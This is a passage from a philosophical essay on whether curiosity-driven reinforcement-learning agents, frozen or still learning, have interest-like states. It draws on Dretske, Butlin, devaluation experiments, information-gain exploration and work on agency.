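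Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the bonus so that, in theory, it can't change which policy is best. With this adjustment, agents with the curiosity module still diverged from agents without a bonus by 0.32 to 0.74. Some of the divergence therefore probably arose because training stopped before the agents had found the best policy. A bonus for acting unpredictably, which has nothing to do with novelty, produced divergences of up to 0.99. A large divergence between two policies is therefore very weak evidence about whether either is curious.

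A better baseline would follow Schulz and Scheuber, who compare a machine with an identical copy that hasn't been through the same history, and repeat the runs. For MiniGrid, this would mean training many agents from the same starting parameters, half with the bonus and half without, and checking whether the two groups differed more from each other than agents within the same group did.

### A policy that never trains on the bonus

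In decoupled training, as in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, one policy explores, and designers evaluate a second policy that learns only from the extrinsic rewards in the first one's experience. The building with two doors offers no points, so the evaluated policy would choose each door half the time, although nearly all its experience came from the right door. If the store contained a prize of 1 point, the evaluated policy would learn to go left more than 99.9% of the time, as long as the exploring policy had gone left often enough to find the prize.

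Learning from another policy's experience requires a correction. In the actor-critic version, the program multiplies the effect of each step by

ρ = π_e(a|s) / π_β(a|s)

which is the probability that the evaluated policy would take the action, divided by the probability that the exploring policy would. At the two doors, each right turn counts for 0.5/0.973, or about 0.5, and each left turn for 0.5/0.027, or about 19. A handful of left turns can therefore have a huge effect, which is one reason why learning becomes unstable when the policies diverge.

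These two policies could help to show what produces a preference for novelty, because they have the same experience but different rewards. In the two-door building, the evaluated policy wouldn't head for unfamiliar places as readily as the exploring one when there were no points to find, so experience alone isn't enough. A neural network trained on a larger world might pick up some curious behaviour indirectly, for instance if unfamiliar places had often contained points, but that behaviour would come from a preference for points rather than for novelty.

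### What set up the behaviour and what sets it off

When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press explains why the bell rings at that moment, but the electrician's wiring explains why the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light. The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), called the press a triggering cause and the wiring a structuring cause.

In the frozen two-door agent, the sight of the doors triggers the right turn. The bonuses the agent earned in training are the structuring cause, since they explain why that sight leads to a right turn and not a left one. The bonus is why the agent explores, as those who favour the bonus module say, but the policy now produces the behaviour without it.

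Dretske thought that learning could both connect a response to a stimulus and give an animal something like a thought, which then explains its behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Some state of the bird's visual system tends to occur when red pellets are in view. The bird learns to peck when in that state, partly because the state accompanies red pellets, which taste good. For Dretske, the state then represents red pellets and, in a minimal sense, the bird pecks because it thinks there are red pellets in front of it.

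On this account, the two-door agent probably does not represent the workshop as unfamiliar. It enters the same internal state whenever it is at the doors, however well it knows the rooms beyond them. As Turner argues about reward in general, training strengthened a response to what the agent could observe, and it could observe the doors but not the visit counts.

An agent that had trained in many buildings might do better. Suppose that doors to unexplored rooms are always shut in these buildings, and the agent leaves doors open behind it. It could learn to head for shut doors because they lead to new rooms. Its internal state when it sees a shut door would then represent an unexplored room in Dretske's sense. It could also be mistaken, for example if a draught blew the door to a familiar room shut. The agent would lose its attraction to each room after a visit, without any memory or further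 training, because the door would now be open. But this isn't quite the fading that we associate with interest, since the agent would also lose its attraction to an unexplored room if a draught blew the door open.

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. An image classifier that learns to label pictures of pandas satisfies them but doesn't seem to be an agent. He also requires the learning process to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning it must select outputs for what they lead to over a series of steps. Temporal difference learning does this when it raises the value of the corridor because the workshop comes next. The classifier's training doesn't, because labelling one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

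On Butlin's view, therefore, an agent remains an agent after it stops learning. He rejects the alternative that only a system still able to learn is an agent, because he thinks an output counts as an action if it has the right kind of history. The frozen agent's right turn has that history. If an engineer trained a second network to copy the frozen policy from a list of situations and correct actions, the copy would turn right just as often. But Butlin would say that the copy performs no actions, because its own training never depended on what its outputs led to.

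This approach suggests an answer to the problem of the twin agent that trained on points. Butlin holds that learning, like natural selection, can give a feature a function, which is to produce the effect that caused learning to preserve it. Right turns persisted in the curious agent because they led to the bonus for an unfamiliar room, and in the twin because they led to points. The two policies therefore have different functions, even though they contain the same numbers. Once the workshop is familiar, the curious agent's right turn no longer performs its function, much as a moth's response to light may not perform its function near a lamp.

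Whether this is enough for interest depends on how much the policy's history counts. The policy's tendency came from novelty and not from outside payoff, which is one of our four marks, but that history can't make the tendency fade. Butlin also says that a goal in his sense isn't what psychologists mean when they contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit.

### Is it only a habit?

A man who starts a new job and absent-mindedly drives to his old office does so out of a habit formed over years of driving there, not out of interest in the office. The frozen agent's walk to a workshop it has already visited 400 times looks like habit too.

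Psychologists test for habits with a procedure called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and offers the lever again without delivering any food. As *Predictive representations* (2024) explains, a rat that presses to get the food should press less, because it no longer wants the food. A rat that presses out of habit should carry on, because the experimenter has done nothing to the pressing itself. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that the experimenter withholds the food because the rat could otherwise learn from receiving it, making it impossible to tell what had guided the rat's choice.

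A good test also checks that the animal hasn't slowed down just because it is full. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of a drink. They could drink that flavour for 45 minutes before one test and a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, though they drank about the same amount before each test.

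The two-door agent works for encounters with unfamiliar things, so familiarity is its equivalent of a full stomach. The engineer could carry the agent straight into the workshop 396 times, bypassing the doors, and then put it in front of them. She should record only its first choice, because walking into the workshop again would give it more experience of the room. As a control, she could carry another copy of the agent into the store 396 times and then repeat the test. Software has been tested this way before. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a simulated animal that learns to get food worth 1, after which poison changes the food's value to −1.

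An agent that planned its route from a map of the building and the current visit counts would go left after time in the workshop, because it would calculate that the right door was worth only 0.145. After time in the store, it would still go right. This difference would be good evidence that its behaviour depended on how familiar that particular room was.

The frozen policy would go right 97.3% of the time in both cases. An agent that used a table of values would also go right, even if it kept learning in the workshop, because it would never walk in from the corridor and so would not correct the corridor's estimate. By this test, the value estimates are as habitual as the policy. Neuroscientists would expect this. According to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), they often model habit as learning without a map of what leads where, and goal-directed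 behaviour as planning with one.

However, the test tells us little about the frozen policy, because we know the result in advance. Nothing that happens in the workshop could change the choices of a policy with fixed parameters and no memory. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn of a related mistake in experiments on people. If the procedure doesn't make the outcome less valuable to participants, their goal-directed actions will look like habits. The engineer's test may have the same problem, because the workshop's familiarity is recorded in the visit count but not in the policy.

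The agent in *Never Give Up* passes a cruder version of the test. Changing the weight on the bonus from 0.3 to 0 means novelty no longer has value for the agent, and in some games this greatly changed its behaviour without further training. But someone had to change the weight, so the result doesn't show that the agent would lose interest in a room by getting to know it.

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, built an agent that does value things less as it gets to know them. They treat boredom as a kind of outcome devaluation, in which taking in information makes similar information less valuable in future. Without this, they argue, an agent that seeks informative outcomes would behave habitually and become obsessed with a few of them. Their agent therefore has an extra model, which learns to predict what will happen next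 without being given the agent's next action. The agent is rewarded according to how much this model improves, so an outcome brings no reward once the model has learned all it can about it.

This gives a clearer account of boredom than the Mario agent's decline on Level 3, but it doesn't show that a frozen policy can get bored. The devaluation happens in the extra model and reaches the policy only through further training. If an engineer froze Yu and colleagues' policy halfway through training, the agent would keep returning to whatever it had found rewarding at that point.

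"Habit" may still be the wrong word for some of what frozen policies do. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues say habits form when someone repeats an action in a specific and stable context. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* notes that some recent accounts tie habit to repetition and question whether it is the same as learning without a map. The Mario policy had never seen Level 3, so it wasn't repeating anything it had done there, and "skill" seems a better description.

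Experiments on animals and people also show that practice doesn't reliably produce habits. Rats often respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after much more, yet *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reports that many studies found no habit even after extensive training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five failed attempts to induce habits. In one procedure, participants learned to avoid electric shocks to each wrist, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one side to see whether people would keep trying to avoid those shocks. Experimenters have to test whether a rat or a person has formed a habit, but the design of a frozen policy without memory already determines whether it can respond to devaluation.

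Someone who locates interest in the policy might reply that the policy has a lasting interest, which need not fade with each discovery. A person can remain interested in astronomy long after she has learned the names of the planets. But we understood a lasting interest as a tendency to become interested in particular things, and she shows that tendency when she becomes absorbed in one question, answers it and moves on to the next. A frozen policy without memory can't do this. At most, it tends to act as a curious agent would have acted at the point when training stopped.

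A policy with memory could pass the test. If the engineer took the agent into the workshop and back to the doors within a single run, its recurrent units might retain information about the visit, and its fixed parameters could then make it turn left in response. The 256 recurrent units in the Mario policy might have allowed something like this, but Pathak and colleagues measured only how far the agent got.

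## Agents that work out what is worth exploring while they act

Even if the Mario policy can remember where it has just been, its tendency to seek new places comes from bonuses it earned in training. Some other agents calculate what is worth exploring before each action, as part of choosing it, so the objection that a bonus arrives too late to guide anything doesn't apply to them.

### Novelty in the choice itself

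Dyna-Q+ is a value-based agent that grew out of Richard Sutton's exploration bonus. It keeps a table of what happened the last time it took each action in each situation. Between real steps, it rehearses by picking an entry from the table and updating its value estimates as if the same thing had just happened again. Rewards can therefore spread backwards through its estimates without the agent repeating the route.

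A table like this can go out of date. In a standard test, an agent learns to reach a goal by going around the left end of a barrier, and after 3,000 steps a shorter route opens at the right end. An agent that rehearses without a bonus never finds the shortcut. Its table contains no such route, so the more it rehearses, the less likely it is to go and look. Dyna-Q+ finds the shortcut because it adds a bonus to every rehearsed reward:

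r + κ√τ

Here τ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that situation, and κ is a small constant. In a variant, the agent adds the bonus only when it chooses an action, taking the one with the highest Q(s, a) + κ√τ. The rehearsals don't include the bonus, so the value estimates don't either.

The two can choose differently. Suppose the building with two doors contains no points and the agent can't turn back once it is through a door. Suppose also that κ is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. The agent last took the left door about 100 steps ago and went straight on into the store. It last took the right door 25 steps ago, but the engineer ended that run while the agent was in the corridor, and the agent hasn't gone from the corridor into the workshop for 10,000 steps.

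| Agent | Left door | Right door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus only at the moment of choice | 0.01 × √100 = 0.10 | 0.01 × √25 = 0.05 | Left |
| Dyna-Q+, after enough rehearsal | 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.19 | 0.05 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.95 | Right |

The variant responds only to how long it has been since it used each door. It will probably take the right door on its next run, because it will have used the left one more recently, but it would do the same if there were a brick wall behind the right door. Its state is directed at the door itself, whereas Dyna-Q+ goes right because of the workshop.

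Freezing the value estimates would also affect the two agents differently. The variant would behave exactly as before, provided it still recorded when it took each action, but Dyna-Q+ would go right every time because its estimate of 0.95 would never change. While it can still rehearse, Dyna-Q+ adjusts much faster than the agent that needed about 35 visits to lose its attraction to a familiar workshop. If the engineer set the workshop's τ to 0, rehearsal would lower the estimate for the right door to 0.05, and the agent would go left without visiting the workshop again.

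Both agents have a state that is directed at something, influences their next choice and doesn't depend on points. But the bonus disappears as soon as the agent takes the action, whether or not it learns anything, and then grows back. After another 10,000 steps the workshop's bonus is back to 1, even if the agent has found the same benches there a thousand times. This makes sense in a world that may change, but it resembles routine checking more than interest.

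*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Intrinsic Motivation Methods* (Rezan, 2025) gave Dyna-Q+ two sets of value estimates, one that includes the bonus and one for the task's reward alone. In five small test worlds, these agents did better than the usual version and were less sensitive to the weight on the bonus. In this design, the attraction to neglected actions is stored separately, in the first set, which an engineer could delete without affecting the agent's knowledge of the task.

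### Planning for information

The time since an action was last tried is a poor guide to how much the agent would learn from it. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) argue that ordinary curiosity bonuses have a similar fault. Such a bonus measures a place's novelty only after the agent reaches it, so it draws the agent back to places that are no longer new. They argue that an agent should use a world model to seek novelty it hasn't met yet.

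*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives the quantity that such an agent should ideally maximize, the expected information gain of an action:

EIG(s, a) = H(s′ | s, a) − average over θ of H(s′ | s, a, θ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. θ stands for the facts about how the world works that the agent doesn't know. The first term is how uncertain the agent is about what the action will lead to. The second is how uncertain it would still be, on average, if it knew θ.

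Suppose the workshop has a lamp that is either always on or always off, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. Its uncertainty about what it will see is 1 bit, and knowing the lamp's state would leave none, so going in has an expected gain of 1 bit. If the workshop instead has a display of coin flips, the uncertainty is again 1 bit, but knowing everything about the display would still leave 1 bit, so the expected gain is 0.

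*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration* proves that the information gain also shrinks to zero as the agent collects observations, under certain conditions. One is that the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the truth. On this account, the agent is attracted to the lamp because it expects to learn from it, and the attraction ends once it has. This fits all four marks better than any bonus for surprise or for rare visits.

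Large neural networks can't calculate the expected gain exactly, so Sekar and colleagues estimate it. They train five networks to predict the result of each action and measure how much the predictions disagree:

D(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ (μ_k − μ̄)²

where K is the number of networks, μ_k is the prediction of one of them and μ̄ is their average. If there were three networks, and they predicted a brightness of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the workshop, D would be (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/2 = 0.09. With enough experience of the coin-flip display, all three would predict the average, and D would be 0.

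Sekar and colleagues describe places the agent has visited as becoming "less interesting" to it. This happens because the five networks train on what the agent found there and begin to agree. Suppose an engineer freezes the agent's beliefs before it has seen the lamp. The agent calculates a gain of 1 bit, goes in and sees that the lamp is on. Since its beliefs can't change, it calculates 1 bit again on every later run. The formula still works and still directs the agent to one particular thing without any external reward, but the learning it predicts never happens.

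Even less remains in the agent that Sekar and colleagues built, because it doesn't plan when it chooses an action. Its actions come from an exploration policy trained on sequences of events that the world model generates. Once training stops, the engineer could delete all five prediction networks and the agent would keep exploring in the same way. On the question of where interest resides, this agent belongs with the Mario policy, although it was better trained. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration* also trains a policy on imagined sequences. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) takes the same approach with a robot, whose world model supplies a curiosity signal that guides its policy towards views that will improve its vision.

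*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested an agent that stays closer to the formula. It counts what has followed each action, uses the counts to calculate how much it expects to learn, updates its values by planning and takes the action with the highest value. The agent moved through a grid with walls, slippery ice and lava that ended the run. Over 10,000 steps it discovered more of the grid than agents with other intrinsic rewards, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slip, and then slid into the lava. An agent rewarded only for its influence over what happens next stayed where it started and never died.

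This is an example of a state that doesn't depend on outside reward. It also shows that the formula makes an agent immune to randomness only to the extent that the agent's beliefs are accurate. A perfect learner would have quickly found out that the ice was random and lost interest in predicting it. When Mantiuk and colleagues moved to an agent that learns from images, they had to calculate the gain after each step, because averaging over every possible result beforehand would have taken too much computation. Practical agents thus often don't calculate the gain before acting, even though doing so is what makes planning for information relevant here.

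### Uncertainty about the present situation

An agent with a frozen model can still find things out. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) separates uncertainty about how the world works from uncertainty about the present situation. For example, someone may not know what milky tea tastes like, or may know the taste but not whether this cup has milk in it.

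Their simulated agents follow active inference, a theory on which brains choose the plans they expect to bring the least surprise, and unwanted outcomes count as surprising. In these agents, the value of a plan is a sum of three expected amounts:

value = information about how the world works + information about the present situation + preferred outcomes

In one simulation, a rat chose between an arm of a maze that always held a small reward and an arm that held a large reward with a probability the rat didn't know. When the true probability was 50%, the rat mostly tried the uncertain arm for about ten trials and then settled on the safe one. When nothing could change the rat's beliefs about the uncertain arm, its chance of choosing that arm stayed constant from trial to trial, as in the lamp example.

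In another simulation, the uncertain arm gave a reward 75% of the time on some trials and 25% on others, and a cue elsewhere in the maze showed which kind of trial it was. The rat already knew all this, and its model of what it would find in each place never changed. On nearly every trial it went to the cue first. The two kinds of trial were equally likely, so the cue provided 1 bit of information. Trying the uncertain arm would have provided only about 0.19 bits, because a reward was possible on either kind of trial. Once the rat had seen the cue, looking at it again would have provided no new information until the next trial.

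So the rat's attraction to the cue has an object, guides what the rat does now and fades once the rat has its answer, all while the parameters stay fixed. Only the rat's belief about the current trial changes. This belief is a form of within-episode memory, and it is not yet clear whether it can replace changes to the parameters.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues also tested whether the rat's attraction to the cue depends on reward, by removing the term for information about the present situation and leaving the rewards unchanged. The rat then ignored the cue and kept choosing the safe arm, even when the other arm had a 75% chance of reward on every trial, so the rewards alone didn't draw it to the cue. Real animals may not separate information from reward so clearly. Schwartenbeck and colleagues discuss an experiment in which monkeys could choose to learn in advance how much water they would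 get, and their preference for knowing was stronger when more water was at stake. The model predicts a constant preference unless one also assumes that higher stakes make choices less random.

In this rat, the same calculation fits both the bonus and the value-estimate accounts of where interest resides. The information term scores what is new to the rat, as a bonus does, and it is also a prediction, which the rat makes before it moves. Since there is only one part, Lewis's worry about two parts that fit a role equally well doesn't arise. There is also no stored policy to consider, because the rat compares its plans afresh each time.

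### Exploration without any bonus

All these agents have a term for novelty or information in their formulas. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, left it out. They trained agents only to maximize the task's reward and proposed that exploration would still appear under three conditions. The agent has to encounter the same environment repeatedly, so that what it finds out stays useful, and it has to remember what it found. Training also has to give actions credit for rewards that arrive much later.

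One task was a bandit, a row of three levers that pay out with different unknown probabilities. The other was a small grid in which the agent had to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and earned more the faster it got there. Each bandit or grid was replaced with a new one after a random number of episodes, 30 on average. The agent was a language model with 3 billion parameters, adapted to estimate the value of each action from a record of its recent actions, observations and rewards. It learned from data produced by a program that acted at random, so it had no curious behaviour to copy.

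Rentschler and Roberts scored the agents on a scale where 0 is the average result of random actions and 1 is what an agent would get if it already knew the best action. On the bandit, their agent scored 0.70 and Thompson sampling scored 0.61. Thompson sampling is a standard method that draws a guess at each lever's payout from its current beliefs, then pulls the lever with the highest guess. They then shortened either the life of each world or the agent's memory, which they measured in tokens, the small units a language model reads as input.

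| Condition | Setting | Bandit | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average episodes per world | 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| | 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| | 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory, in tokens | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| | 32 | −0.052 | not given |

With worlds that lasted one episode on average, or with very little memory, the agents did no better than chance. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration vanishes without recurring worlds or memory. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they measure reward, not exploration. If the world changes after every episode, an agent that tries every lever will also score about 0, because nothing it learns is useful later. An agent that immediately forgets what it learns can't benefit from exploring either.

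The agents' behaviour is better evidence. On the bandit, their choices were varied at first and became more predictable as their record in memory grew. On one grid, over ten trials, they spread outwards from the start. They spent almost none of their time at the goal in the first three episodes, and about 2% of it there from the eighth episode on. Their parameters were fixed, so the record in memory must have produced the change.

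The condition about later rewards was not necessary on the bandit. Rentschler and Roberts trained some agents to maximize reward in the current episode only, and these explored about as well as the others. On the grid, the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. To explain the bandit result, they suggest that the network's estimates vary seemingly at random when its record is short, which makes it act as if it were using Thompson sampling. They haven't established this, but if it is right, these agents tried different levers because their estimates were unsteady, not in order to learn, and stopped when the estimates settled.

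Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, get exploration from reward in another way, by scoring a policy on the best of several tries. Suppose one of two levers pays 1 and the other pays nothing, and there is a 75% chance that the right-hand one pays. With one try, the best policy is always to pull the right-hand lever. With two tries under the same policy, the best policy is to pull it 75% of the time, which raises the chance of at least one payout from 75% to about 81%. When it is certain which lever pays, the best policy is to pull only that lever.

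This is hedging rather than interest. The policy pulls the left-hand lever a quarter of the time whatever happened on the previous try, so it isn't getting to know anything in particular, and its exploration doesn't fade until more training changes the policy. Rentschler and Roberts's agents come much closer to interest. They try a particular lever or route because their record lacks information about it, and they stop once the record contains enough. The mark of interest they may lack is independence from outside reward, because they were trained only on reward.

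### A means to a reward

Nate Soares, who writes about AI risk, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that people confuse three things. Curiosity can be something we enjoy and care about for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave us, or a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world. An AI that achieves difficult things will need the behaviours. It will have to notice when something surprises it and keep working until it understands, but it won't necessarily care about finding things out. Soares compares this with survival. A robot can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it, so it has a reason to avoid trucks even if it doesn't fear death.

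Rentschler and Roberts more or less concede the point when they introduce their idea with a child playing hide-and-seek, who looks in unfamiliar places "not out of intrinsic curiosity" but because it may help her catch more of her friends later. A commenter on Soares's essay goes further and predicts that a well-trained agent could look curious without valuing information for its own sake, and would not be curious in some cases where an onlooker would expect it to be.

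But a tendency can outlast the benefit that produced it. Another commenter on the essay accepts that evolution explains why he doesn't want to die, but says that having a million offspring wouldn't make him content with death. Human curiosity may also have begun as a means, if Nagel is right that it helps animals to find food later, yet nobody concludes from this that people are never really curious. So the fact that an agent learned to explore for points doesn't by itself rule out interest.

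A trained agent could keep exploring when exploration is no longer useful. Suppose an engineer freezes an agent that has learned in worlds lasting 30 episodes and puts it in one that will end after a single episode. The agent has no way to know this, so it will probably try unfamiliar levers even though nothing it learns can help it later. It may still be interested only in the reward that exploration usually leads to, just as a man who searches his coat for keys he left at the office is interested only in the keys.

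The key test is whether the agent would still explore when its own record gives it no reason to expect a reward. Nagel's octopuses passed a similar test, because hunger made no difference to how much they explored plastic toys. For the bandit agent, the engineer could add levers that light up in different colours but never give a reward, and let the agent's record show this. An agent interested in the levers would keep pulling them until it knew the colours, while an agent trained only on points would probably ignore them, since the colours never helped it to score. Rentschler and Roberts didn't run this test, but in some of their grid trials the agent found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring.

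## Whether continued learning makes a difference in kind

The agents that Rentschler and Roberts trained had fixed parameters, but they could still respond to what they had just found out, and their behaviour changed as their records grew. The two-door policy also has fixed parameters, but it can't respond in this way. It goes right 97.3% of the time however often it has been in the workshop. Agents that keep learning also differ from one another, because an engineer can turn off the bonus module and leave the learning on.

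### Four cases

A frozen agent without memory makes choices that depend only on its fixed parameters, its current observation and chance. If it observes the same thing twice, each action has the same probability both times, whatever happened in between.

A frozen agent with within-episode memory also has fixed parameters, but its choice depends on a memory m as well, which changes at every step by a fixed rule g:

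m ← g(m, observation, action)

At the start of each run, m is blank again.

An online learner without a bonus changes its parameters as it acts, but only in response to the extrinsic reward:

θ ← θ + update(r_extrinsic)

An online learner with a bonus does the same with the combined reward:

θ ← θ + update(r_extrinsic + β × r_intrinsic)

Online learners can have within-episode memory too, but the comparison is simpler if they don't.

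Suppose all four agents start with the preferences of the two-door policy, 0.55 for the right door and 0.19 for the left, and a temperature of 0.1. The workshop's count then rises from 4 to 400, while an engineer holds the other counts at 100. The building contains no points. The right door is now worth 0.145, and the left door is still worth 0.19. The table shows how often each agent goes right once it has had time to adjust, assuming a learner's preferences follow its value estimates.

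| Case | What can change while it acts | Goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no memory | Nothing | 97% |
| Frozen, with within-episode memory | Its memory of the current run | 39% if it has learned to match the doors' current values; 97% again at the start of the next run |
| Online learner, no bonus | Its parameters, through the task's reward | 50% |
| Online learner, with bonus | Its parameters, through the task's reward and the bonus | 39% |

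The learner with a bonus falls to 39% slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1, it still goes right 97% of the time after one more visit to the workshop, 76% after 20 visits and 40% after 60. A frozen agent with memory could change its choice after a single visit.

The learner without a bonus ends up at 50% because it receives no reward, so its estimates for both doors fall to 0. They would have fallen to 0 even if the workshop's count had stayed at 4. This agent loses its attraction to the workshop, but not by becoming more familiar with it, so continued learning alone doesn't make a state interest-like.

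### The argument from fading

The case for a difference in kind rests on one mark of interest, which is that it fades as the agent learns about its object. This fading requires a lasting change in the agent, and a frozen agent without memory doesn't undergo one. After walking round the workshop 400 times, it returns to the doors in exactly the condition it was in before its first visit. It has learned nothing, so it can't register that it has learned anything. It therefore has at most the outward pattern of interest.

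The argument rules out an interest-like state in only one of the four cases, and it doesn't show that any learner has one.

### Adaptation and agency

Some accounts of agency also treat adaptation as central, which might seem to support the same conclusion. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the habit of treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop learning. A program that learns backgammon or Go, for example, plays a vast number of games until it plays well, and then its training ends. If learning is such a search, a curiosity bonus is a training aid that the designer can remove once the policy is good enough.

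Abel and colleagues want researchers to treat learning as adaptation instead, and to study agents that never stop improving. But they call this a shift of emphasis and don't deny that a frozen policy is an agent. It would be hard for them to deny it, since they also complain that the field has no standard model of an agent.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one the other 10%. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left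 90% of the time, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

By this definition, a trained policy is generally not an agent, because it is frozen. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues likewise count a thermostat as an agent only together with its design process. If the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

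We can apply their test to the two doors by having an engineer rebuild the house so that the unfamiliar workshop is behind the left door. A frozen policy without memory still goes right 97% of the time. An online learner with a bonus eventually goes right less than 3% of the time. An online learner without a bonus doesn't respond to the workshop's new location, but it would respond if the engineer moved a prize, so it adapts to points and not to novelty.

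Kenton and colleagues also test whether an agent values something for its own sake by cutting the thing off from its consequences and checking whether the agent still adapts to changes in it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, so it valued its position only as a means. The same method could test whether curiosity depends on external reward. An engineer could remove all the points from unfamiliar rooms, let the agent learn that they are gone, and then move the unfamiliar room. If the agent still follows it, it values novelty itself. A frozen agent without memory can't take this test, since it can't learn that the points are gone.

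This seems to be good support for a difference in kind, though that depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method may find different agents when the modeller includes different variables. They analyse an actor-critic system as two agents, an actor that follows the critic's output and a critic whose goal is to predict the reward, but they accept a coarser description of it as a single agent. They also think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Someone who includes that process in the system can count the frozen policy as part of an agent.

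Butlin, who counts frozen systems as agents because of how they learned, still sees some appeal in requiring that agents remain able to learn. On his account, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. Because this account relies on history, he accepts the odd consequence that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't be an agent at first. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems that use a model of the world to search ahead can act for reasons. That ability depends on how a system chooses, and a system with fixed parameters could have it.

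None of these accounts is about interest. The man who drives to his old office by mistake is an agent the whole way there, but he has no interest in the office. Inferring that a frozen policy can't be interested because it isn't an agent requires the further claim that only agents can be interested in things. That claim is plausible, but none of these works defends it. The argument from fading is more direct and doesn't depend on that claim.

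### What memory can do

An opponent can reply that an agent can register what has happened without changing its parameters. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent built on a language model whose parameters never change. It explores business software by changing a field in a record and checking what else changes. If editing the quantity of an item also changes the total, it writes down a rule that links the two, which it can refine or drop later when the software changes. It adapts only by revising this list of rules. Once the agent has finished exploring, it answers questions from the list and can't experiment any more, so it can learn in the first stage but not in the second, even though its parameters are the same in both.

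A frozen model can also help compute a curiosity bonus. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, used a sequence model, which predicts the next observation from a record of the run so far. Its predictions improve as the record grows, though its parameters stay the same. To measure how much the model learned from an observation, they hid it and checked how much worse the model predicted the rest of the run. They then trained a policy to seek the observations that helped most.

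Elmoznino and colleagues prove that when each situation depends partly on the one before and partly on chance, no bonus computed from such predictions over a finite run always equals the information gained. One reason is that an observation can improve a prediction without improving the agent's model of how the world works. An agent that sees it is in the corridor can better predict that it will see the workshop next, even if it already knows the floor plan. In simpler settings, where the result of an action doesn't depend on the current situation, such as choosing which of several experiments to do next, the bonus approaches the true information gain as the run gets longer.

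These limits apply to measuring what the model has learned. The proof assumes the frozen model learns from its record as well as any reasoner could, so it gives no reason to doubt that memory can register learning.

Many agents also update their parameters only after a long run, so during the run those parameters are as fixed as a frozen agent's. If interest required parameters that change from moment to moment, these agents would lack it for nearly all of their training. And if an engineer planned to update an agent at midnight but cancelled at eleven, it would be strange for her decision to determine whether the agent had been interested in the workshop that afternoon.

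Someone who thinks continued learning makes a difference in kind can answer that the agent was storing experience for its next update during the afternoon, and so had the capacity to lose interest even if no update ever used that experience. That seems right, but then the stored experience is what matters, and stored experience is a kind of memory.

The opponent can also argue that a state can exist at a moment without ever getting the chance to change. A woman who dies halfway through a detective story was interested in how it ended. But her interest would have faded if she had finished the book, whereas the frozen agent without memory has in effect finished it 400 times without changing.

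In a harder version of the argument, an engineer copies a learner's policy just before its first choice and freezes the copy. At the doors, both agents have the same numbers and so go right with the same probability. If the learner is interested in the workshop and the copy is not, the difference lies in something that plays no part in this choice. Lewis's account might still count the copy's state as interest-like, because it refers only to typical effects, which a particular instance of a state can lack. That depends on whether states of that sort typically fade, which in turn depends on whether we compare the copy with learners or with other frozen copies, and neither comparison is obviously right.

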